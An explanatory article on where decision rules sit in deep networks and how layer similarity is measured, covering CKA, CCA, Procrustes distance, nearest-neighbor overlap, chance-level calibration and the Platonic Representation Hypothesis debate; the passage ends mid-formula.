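# Where decision rules sit in deep networks, and whether early layers can differ while late layers agree

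## What would it mean for a decision rule to sit in a layer?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an answer by passing numbers through a series of steps called layers. Two networks can give the same answers while processing the numbers differently along the way. People often assume that such networks differ mostly in their early layers and are alike in their late ones, so the rule that decides the answer must sit late. Testing this requires care because "the rule sits in a layer" can mean several things.

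### Layers, activations and seeds

artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, writes a network as a chain of nested functions. With $L$ layers it looks like this:

$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x))))$$

Each layer is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The simplest kind of layer computes each number it returns by taking a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, then applying a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The multipliers in these sums are the weights. Each position in the returned list is a unit, and the values the units take for a given input are the layer's activations. The last layer returns the answer, often as one score per category. The layers before it are the hidden layers.

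Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the error on some examples, a procedure known as gradient descent. Different starting values can lead to quite different final weights. The chapter gives a small example with three yes-or-no inputs, where the network should return y if x is true and z if x is false. A hand-built solution has two hidden units, one that turns on when x and y are both true and one that turns on when x is false and z is true, and the output layer adds them up. In the trained network, one hidden unit also responds strongly only when x and y are both true, but the other is positive in every case *except* when x is false and z is true. This second unit's signal is inverted, and the output layer corrects for that by giving it a negative weight. The trained network comes within 1% of the right answer on every input.

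The random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. Training the same design with two seeds gives two separate copies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of small language model. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly steady across seeds, but the individual answers varied. Agreement between copies settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Two networks with the same outputs" is therefore an idealization, since the outputs of real pairs can differ widely even when their accuracy matches.

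Networks also vary in their number of layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the whole. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers are similar. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) fed 2,048 web texts to pairs of language models and looked up, for one text, which ten others produced the most similar activations at a given layer. The lists for layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had seven texts in common. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the relative depths of these two layers are about 0.31 and 0.48.

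### Cutting a network in two

Researchers need activations for more than one input to compare networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as its activations for a set of inputs, arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Representational similarity is how alike two such tables are, while functional similarity is how alike two networks' outputs are on the same inputs.

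The table for layer $\ell$ comes from running only the first $\ell$ layers, and everything after that works from the table alone. So the network splits into an early part $h_\ell$ and a late part $g_\ell$:

$$f(x) = g_\ell(h_\ell(x)), \qquad h_\ell = f_\ell \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad g_\ell = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_{\ell+1}$$

Nothing in the mathematics favors one value of $\ell$. We can cut a ten-layer network after layer 1, which leaves nine layers in the late part, or after layer 9, which leaves one. The late part turns a representation into the answer wherever we cut, so we can't use that fact to locate the rule.

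*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) gives an example of two hypothetical networks that sort pictures into red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares. The shape-first network separates circles from squares in its first layer and splits each group by color in its second. The color-first network does the reverse. After the first layer of the shape-first network, the nearest neighbors of a red circle are circles of either color. In the color-first network, they are red things of either shape. After the second layer, both networks have the same four groups.

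In this hypothetical example, the shape-first network's first layer must still carry the color of each picture, because the second layer receives no other input. The first layer's activations contain color information but are not yet organized by color.

### Three senses of location

In one sense, a decision rule is the whole mapping from a network's inputs to its answers. The shape-first and color-first networks have the same rule in this sense, and it doesn't sit in any single layer because all the layers together produce it. Saying that two networks have the same mapping requires specifying which inputs are compared and what counts as the same. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may match on one set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and differ on inputs of another kind. Two networks may also pick the same category for every picture while one gives it a score of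 51% and the other 99%.

"The rule" can instead mean the readout, the part that turns one layer's activations into an answer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reduce the matter to a network with two layers and no nonlinear step:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here the input weights $W_1$ produce the hidden representation $W_1 x$, and the readout weights $W_2$ turn it into the output. The paper proves that the same function can arise from different hidden representations, and that the same representation can serve different functions. In the sorting example, once a layer holds four separate groups, one readout can name the shape, another can name the color, and a third can pick out the red circles. The readout determines which question the network answers, so it is reasonable to say that the rule sits there. But what counts as the readout depends on which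 layer we choose, because every hidden layer has one, namely all the layers after it. Researchers can also add a readout by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the layer's activations.

In a third sense, a decision rule sits in the layer where the answer becomes fixed. Suppose both networks only have to detect whether a picture shows a red circle. The shape-first network can rule out a red square after one layer, while the color-first network has only grouped it with other red things and needs its second layer. For a blue circle, the color-first network needs one layer and the shape-first network needs two. Both networks give the same answer for every picture, but the layer where that answer becomes fixed depends on the network and the picture.

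*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) credits Baldock and colleagues with the name prediction depth for the layer at which a model commits to its answer. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, give a formula for essentially the same quantity. If $\hat{y}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the answer for input $i$ as read at layer $\ell$, the answer stabilizes at

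$$s_i = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_i^{(k)} = \hat{y}_i^{(L)} \text{ for all } k \geq \ell\}$$

which is the earliest layer from which every reading matches the final one. They applied it to TabPFN-3, a model that predicts labels for rows of a table, by attaching the model's own output stage to each of its 24 main layers. Across 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions reached their final class early, by layer 9, and stayed there. The activations for those same inputs went on changing, and changed sharply near the output. Nor were the later layers useless in general. With a separate readout fitted to each layer, accuracy on 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. An answer can therefore be readable, and even settled, well before the network has finished rearranging its activations.

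By contrast, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that when language models predict the next word, later layers replace roughly 60–80% of the top guesses read from early layers. In both cases, a later layer may have been able to change a settled answer even if it didn't. Researchers study this causal question with interventions such as activation patching, which replaces activations at one place in the network with those from another input.

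### Three claims to test apart

The assumption about early and late layers consists of three claims: that networks with the same outputs differ in their early layers, that their late layers agree, and that this late agreement shows the rule is in the late layers. The first two can be tested by measurement, and either could be true without the other. For example, two networks might agree near the input and near the output and differ only in the middle.

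The claim about where the rule sits is an inference, and it is questionable even in the sorting example, where both measurements come out as assumed. The shape-first network does half of its sorting in the first layer. Someone who concluded from the two networks' identical last layers that the rule sits in the last layer would be crediting that layer with a distinction between circles and squares that the first layer had already made.

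Some of the agreement is also guaranteed in advance. Networks with identical outputs agree at the output by definition, so a high score there on a similarity measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) adds no information. The networks also agree at the input, because they receive the same images. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), an early comparison of image networks trained from different seeds, argued that layers just before the output must be similar for the outputs to match, and that layers near the input are fairly similar partly because they stay close to the same data. It found very low similarity in most of the convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. The argument about the last layers is a little too strong, since a readout may ignore part of what a layer contains, and two networks can differ in that part. Measurements are still needed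 to show how far back from the output the agreement extends, and whether it extends further than the agreement that starts from the input.

### Why the location matters

Most findings in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, come from a single trained network. Whether they hold for another network depends on what the two share and where. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) separates claims about what a component does from claims about its position, such as that components with a certain function occur halfway through the network. Trott examined Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine copies of each size trained from different random seeds. The study tracked attention heads, which draw information from other words in the text, and specifically those that attend to the previous word. These heads emerged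 at about the same point in training in all the copies, but their position in the network was less consistent.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small language models from new seeds, up to 50 times per design, and looked for each attention head's best match in the same layer of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average match score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. A middle-layer head in one copy may therefore have no close counterpart in another. The residual stream, the running total of activations that all the heads add to, was much more stable than the heads.

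That stability may help explain why readouts can be transferred between models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted linear maps between the residual streams of 11 language models (110 ordered pairs) at a relative depth of 0.75. They used each map to transfer a readout that scores whether a candidate answer is correct. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the transferred readout achieved only 16% of the gain of the target model's own readout on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 77% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Adding unlabeled question-and-answer pairs to the map's data raised these figures to 88% and 98%. A transferred readout for the sentiment of reviews matched the target's own, at 89.6% accuracy, when the map's data included reviews. Its accuracy dropped to 57.5%, not far above guessing,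 when the data contained only school mathematics problems. Layers at matched depths can therefore correspond closely, but how well a map between them transfers a readout depends on the inputs used to fit it.

Location also bears on how a network behaves on new inputs. Suppose the training pictures had included only red circles and blue squares. A network that sorts by color and one that sorts by shape would agree on all of them but disagree on a red square. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation with strings of parentheses. Their 270 small networks differed in seed, data order and settings, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On those strings, checking whether the numbers of opening and closing marks are equal gave the same answers as checking whether the marks nest properly. On new strings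 with equal numbers but faulty nesting, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, while a small cluster judged by the first symbol alone.

Networks with attention heads that tracked the nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. But when the researchers disabled such heads, they found that some had been counteracting the nesting rule. The heads were therefore a good predictor of which rule a network followed, even though the network didn't carry out the rule in them.

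## How is agreement between two networks measured at a given layer?

Researchers compare two networks at a layer by running both on the same inputs and reducing the two tables of activations to one number. The tables almost never match entry by entry, even for networks trained identically except for the random seed, because nothing in training makes the fifth unit of one correspond to the fifth unit of the other. The tables may also have different numbers of columns. A useful similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables, and common measures vary in which ones they ignore.

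### Linear CKA step by step

The best-known measure is linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each network, we compute how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two sets of similarities. This avoids having to match units between the networks.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables, each with $n$ inputs as rows. We start by centering them, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. Without this step, a unit with high activations for every input would make all the inputs look alike. Next we take every pair of inputs, multiply their two rows entry by entry and add up the products. The result is large and positive when both inputs push the same units the same way from their averages, and negative when they push them in opposite ways. These numbers fill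 two new tables:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}$$

Both have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, however many units the layers have. Finally we multiply matching entries of $K$ and $L$, add up the products, and divide by the overall size of each table:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

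Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 when $K$ and $L$ are proportional, and 0 when no unit of one layer correlates with any unit of the other.

The pictures of circles and squares from the previous section make a small example. Let $x_1$ be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let $x_2$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose a layer has two units, which output $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each unit's output already averages zero over the four inputs. The red circle's dot product is 2 with itself, 0 with the blue circle, 0 with the red square and −2 with the blue square.

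Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, so that its units hold $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each unit mixes shape and color, but all the pairwise products stay the same, so CKA between the layer and its rotated copy is 1. Next, stretch the second unit instead, so that the layer holds $(x_1, 3x_2)$. The red circle's products become 10 with itself, −8 with the blue circle, 8 with the red square and −10 with the blue square. Over all sixteen pairs this gives

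$$\text{CKA} = \frac{160}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{1312}} \approx 0.78$$

A linear readout could undo the stretch by multiplying the second unit by one third, so it could compute the same functions from either layer, even though the score has dropped well below 1.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should not ignore every invertible linear change to a layer's activations $X$, even though the next layer can absorb such a change. Replacing $X$ by $XA$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's output the same. The paper gives two reasons for its position. First, a measure that ignores all these changes gives every full-rank representation the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set. Second, gradient descent is sensitive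 to scale, and separately trained networks tend to develop the same large directions of variation, so scale is part of what the networks have in common.

### What the other measures ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one layer's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Rotations, stretches and any other invertible linear change leave the result alone. The link to CKA shows up when we break each layer into its separate directions of variation. With $u_i$ for the directions and $\lambda_i$ for the amount of variation along each, CKA becomes

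$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

The average squared correlation in CCA uses the same sum without the $\lambda$s. CCA therefore gives equal weight to the dominant direction and to one in which the activations barely vary, whereas CKA gives the low-variance direction almost no weight, even if the readout depends on it. Two variants of CCA aim for a compromise. SVCCA drops the lowest-variance directions beforehand, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activations.

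Linear regression can measure agreement by predicting each unit in one layer from a weighted sum of the other layer's units. The score is the share of the variation that the predictions capture. Linear changes to the predicting layer don't affect the score, but changes to the predicted layer can, so the score can depend on which network is used to predict the other.

The Procrustes distance comes from rotating one table until it fits the other as closely as possible and measuring what is left over. For tables $A$ and $B$ with inputs as rows, centered and scaled to an overall size of 1, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, write it as

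$$d(A,B) = \lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a table's singular values. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale.

Unit-by-unit matching is stricter. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called soft matching, which pairs each unit with its closest counterpart and averages the correlations, splitting units between partners when the layers have different numbers of units. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, but a rotation lowers it because it mixes the units together.

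Nearest-neighbor overlap drops the units and almost all of the distances. For each input $i$ we list the $k$ other inputs with the closest activations in network A, do the same in network B, and count how many appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \lvert N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\rvert$$

Wolfram and Schein compared such lists for language models. Neither the order within a list nor the distances to inputs outside it affects the comparison.

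Suppose the first layer of the shape-first network holds $(3x_1, x_2)$ and the first layer of the color-first network holds $(x_1, 3x_2)$. To show how much these measures can differ, the table compares the shape-first layer with a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees and with the color-first layer.

| Measure | Rotated copy | Color-first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.22 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
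| Linear regression | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = perfect fit) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Unit-by-unit matching | 0.63 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

Whether these two networks "differ in their early layers" depends on the measure. The two layers are identical under CCA, regression and unit matching, since each has one unit for shape and one for color, but their nearest neighbors don't overlap at all. The regression score is the relevant one for finding out what a linear readout could extract, while CKA or neighbor overlap better shows how a layer has organized the inputs so far.

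### Tests of the measures

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers test similarity measures on cases where they expect a particular result. Kornblith and colleagues reasoned that if two networks differ only in their starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each layer except the output, they used the measure being tested to find the most similar layer in every other copy, then checked whether it was at the same position.

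Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 22.2% for CKA without its normalizing step. Averaging the CCA correlations found it 1.4% of the time, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Other versions of CCA scored between about 10% and 15%.

This is good evidence that CKA can rank layers. It is weaker evidence that the size of the score is meaningful, because the right layer can have the highest score even when that score is modest. CCA's failure also depended on the kind of network. In Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures passed the test, and one version of CCA was among the best.

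Ding and colleagues ran a similar check on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Whether two seeds produced similar layers depended on the measure. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. According to CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers once they were four or five positions apart.

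CKA did worse on a second test, which checked whether each measure could detect damage to a layer. The researchers deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variation, and trained probes to predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. Damage counted as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. CKA detected it only after 97% of the directions had been deleted, when the probes' accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% of the directions deleted and accuracy at about 70%, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at about 75%. This fits the formula above, in which directions with little variation contribute almost nothing to CKA. In a larger set of comparisons with probe accuracy and with performance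 on unusual inputs, the Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, though on some tests with unusual inputs no measure did better than chance.

Wu and colleagues instead judged measures by how well they separated 35 image networks into families that differ in design or training method. Linear CKA was near the top, along with representational similarity analysis, a closely related method from neuroscience that correlates tables of pairwise dissimilarities. Soft matching also did well, while linear regression separated the families less clearly. This isn't necessarily a flaw in regression, because networks from different families may contain much the same linearly readable information, and a measure of that information should then score them as similar.

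### High and low scores that mislead

The work of Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, shows how loosely CKA is tied to behavior. They take a layer's activations $X$, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are (the set $S$), and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered table approaches

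$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}(X)}, \qquad \text{PR}(X) = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio PR measures how many directions the activations effectively use. If one input is far from its position in the other table, the first factor is about $1/n$, so one outlier among tens of thousands of images can push CKA close to zero for two otherwise identical tables.

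The same can happen when a whole group of activations moves. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, researchers shifted part of the last hidden layer's activations in a direction that crossed no boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell toward 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

They also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between all pairs of its own layers. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. Making its first and last layers look alike lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, as did making all its layers look as different as possible. Networks trained to produce maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot had accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. In one of the altered networks, training had moved the representations of a group of images from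 a single category far away from the rest.

These networks were built to fool the measure, and Davari and colleagues accept that such changes may never arise in many applications. But the weakness isn't purely artificial, since earlier work they cite traced high CKA between the late layers of very large networks to a few dominant data points.

Early layers score high because two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. Any two networks will therefore agree there to some extent. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had swamped with random noise, and found a CKA of 0.99. That was higher than the 0.95 they found for a trained network and a version of it trained further on related images.

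Their correction builds a table $K^0$ of pairwise similarities from the raw inputs and subtracts the part of each layer's table that $K^0$ can predict:

$$\tilde{K} = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the multiple of $K^0$ that leaves the smallest remainder. CKA on the corrected tables was 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair. Two networks that both preserve the arrangement of the raw images are alike in that respect, but the corrected score measures only what they have in common beyond it. This matters when comparing early and late layers, because the raw CKA scores of early layers include resemblance that needs no training.

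### Chance level

A score means little until we know what two unrelated representations would get. The usual way to find out is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that the activations for one input stand beside the other network's activations for a different input. Any correspondence is then accidental, but CKA does not drop to zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over all shuffles exactly:

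$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}(X)\,\text{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

In the small example, the participation ratio is 2 for $(x_1, x_2)$ and about 1.22 for $(x_1, 3x_2)$. With only four inputs, the chance level is 0.52, so the score of 0.78 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seemed. For the shape-first and color-first layers, the chance level is 0.41, so their score of 0.22 is below chance.

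Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two things that inflate scores in practice. One is width. If a layer's $d$ units vary independently and equally, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as $d/n$, the number of units divided by the number of inputs. When $d$ is no longer small next to $n$, the exact formula gives about $d/(n+d)$. Two tables of pure random numbers with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs would therefore score around 0.8. Real layers vary in far fewer directions than they have units, so their chance levels are lower, but wider models can still look more alike simply because they are wider. Nearest-neighbor overlap largely escapes the problem. Its chance level is

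$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

whatever the width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs.

The other inflating factor is the search over layers. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest. The largest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If model A has $L_A$ layers and model B has $L_B$, there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs, and the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

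$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes its spread and $C$ is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from two 12-layer models to two 48-layer models multiplies the number of pairs by 16 but raises the second term by only about a quarter. Since deep models also tend to be wide, the two effects usually come together.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the rows many times, note the score each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score rescales whatever lies above the threshold:

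$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. When the reported figure is a maximum over layer pairs, the method applies each shuffle to all the layers of one model and takes the maximum again, so that the threshold also accounts for the search over pairs.

Calibration and the correction of Cui and colleagues address separate problems. Shuffling breaks the pairing between inputs, but it cannot remove similarity between the networks that comes from the inputs themselves. Two scrambled networks with a CKA of 0.99 on the same photographs could still score far above chance after calibration.

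### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These details determine the outcome of one of the best-known debates about similarity between networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if they differ in training goal, data and type of input. It compared 78 image networks and found that those that solved more of a set of test tasks resembled each other more.

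Their most striking evidence came from comparing language models with image models. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, and checked whether pictures that were neighbors in an image model had captions that were neighbors in a language model. Better language models overlapped more with image models. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it also compares the exact distances between things as unrelated as an orange and Bill Gates.

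The highest overlap for ordinary language and image models was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbors were the same. This is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers but far from 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether it is strong agreement. Their figure was also a maximum over all layer pairs.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of image and language models, with widths of up to eight times the number of inputs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's rank in capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while that for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The uncalibrated CKA correlation of 0.86 need not conflict with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a trend can be consistent without being steep.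 Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that calibrating the maximum similarity across layer pairs can remove a trend with model size. The threshold for the maximum lies near the highest chance level of any layer pair. With neighbor overlap, every pair has the same chance level, so calibration treats small and large models alike. With CKA, the chance level depends on the participation ratio. In some model families the largest participation ratio rises quickly with model size, so calibration lowers the scores of larger models more. The layer that sets the threshold may also differ from the layer where the models agree.

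They tested this on four families of language models, each paired with 17 image models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA over layer pairs.

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Convergence in overall geometry is still an open question, because a trend that disappears when we calibrate a maximum is not evidence for convergence and is only weak evidence against it.

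The reply also has weaknesses. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The result at fixed depth relies on capping extreme activations first, as Huh and colleagues did. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trend at mid-depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap, the measure that had survived calibration.

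Shi and colleagues put the rival claims into one scheme, the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, which orders tests of agreement by strength. If two models agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the ranking of those distances, and hence on every input's nearest neighbors. The reverse does not hold, because a change that distorts all the distances but keeps their order leaves the nearest neighbors unchanged and can still lower CKA. Two models can therefore pass a weak test and fail a strong one without contradiction. In the image and language models they tested, however, order-preserving distortion explained almost none of the disagreement about distances, most of which was irregular.

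Even neighbor overlap depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the Wikipedia test from 1,024 pictures to a million while still counting ten neighbors, and the link between capability and overlap became much weaker. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of such changes to scale, because the ten nearest of a million pictures are much closer matches than the ten nearest of a thousand. In their own test, enlarging the set from 256 to 16,384 pictures cut the typical overlap between image and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about 2 to about 14 times the chance level. When they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

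The choice of captions also affects the results. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured neighbor overlap for 21 newer language models. The correlation between overlap and the models' scores on a broad knowledge test was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Calibration did not change the second figure. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a school mathematics test. The study also compares overlap across different pairs of trained models, which is a more intuitive yardstick than shuffling. With good captions, image and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, higher than that between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained specifically to match the two. Pairs of models that work on the same type of input reached about 0.5.

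### What a maximum over layers leaves out

Most of these results report the maximum similarity over layer pairs, which shows only that some layer of one model resembles some layer of another. Two models that agree only near the input can get the same score as two that agree only near the output, and the best match can be between an early layer of one model and a late layer of the other. The trends in the Platonic debate therefore cannot show where in the networks the agreement lies.

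Testing whether early layers differ while late layers agree requires scores for layers at matched depths or for every pair of layers. Researchers can also stitch the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and test whether the combined network still works. Herbst and colleagues published scores for every pair of layers on the Wikipedia pictures. The highest overlap between the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. The final layers never had the highest score, and in some pairs of models they scored far below it.

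## Must networks with the same outputs have similar inner layers?

Two networks can give the same output for every input while their hidden layers arrange those inputs very differently. An example with four inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this.

### Two constructed pairs

Take the four pictures again, with $x_1$ for shape (+1 for a circle) and $x_2$ for color (+1 for red). Network A's hidden layer holds $(x_1, 0)$ and network B's holds $(x_1, 3x_2)$. Both networks read out only the first unit, so both output $x_1$ and name every shape correctly. Their hidden layers have a CKA of

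$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16}{4\,\sqrt{1312}} \approx 0.11$$

which is below the chance level of 0.37 for these two layers. The score can go lower still. If B's second unit holds $c\,x_2$, CKA is $1/\sqrt{1+c^4}$, or about 0.01 when $c$ is 10, and the output never changes.

A and B have the same readout and follow the same rule, but they ignore color in different places. A drops color in its first layer, while B carries it forward and drops it in the readout. Their shared readout is therefore weaker support than it seems for the view that rules lie in the readout. Low similarity between hidden layers is also no evidence that two networks decide differently, since A and B follow the same rule despite handling color differently.

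Networks with the same hidden layer can also have different outputs. Suppose both hidden layers hold $(x_1, x_2)$, but one network reads out $x_1$ and the other reads out $x_2$. CKA is now 1, yet the outputs agree on only two of the four pictures, the red circle and the blue square, which is the rate expected by chance. Because only the readouts differ, this example is the strongest case for placing the decision rule in the readout.

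But we can get the same change of rule without changing the readout. In the network that reads out $x_1$ from its first unit, we can change the first layer so that the two hidden units swap contents. The layer then holds $(x_2, x_1)$ and the network outputs $x_2$, although the layer's CKA with the original is still 1. The rule therefore depends on the layer and the readout together.

CKA can also be close to 1 when the information needed for the answer is gone. If we switch off the first unit in B, its layer becomes $(0, 3x_2)$. The altered layer has a CKA of 0.99 with B's intact layer, but no readout can use it to tell circles from squares. A's layer, which works exactly as well as B's for naming shapes, scored 0.11.

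### What a second layer can undo or ignore

The same freedom exists in any two-layer network with no nonlinear step, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. The output depends on the weights only through their product $W_2W_1$, so $W_1$ can change in two ways without changing the output.

The second matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer, such as rotating, stretching or mixing the hidden units. Some other changes have no effect on the output. If $N$ is a matrix with $W_2 N = 0$, adding $N$ to $W_1$ puts new activity into the hidden layer that never reaches the output, as with B's color unit.

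Braun and colleagues worked out every first layer that allows a network to fit its training data as well as possible. They divide the directions in the input into those the task needs, those that vary in the data but don't matter for the task, and those that never vary in the data. Every optimal first layer then has the form

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top} + \Gamma_1 P_i + \Gamma_2 P_u$$

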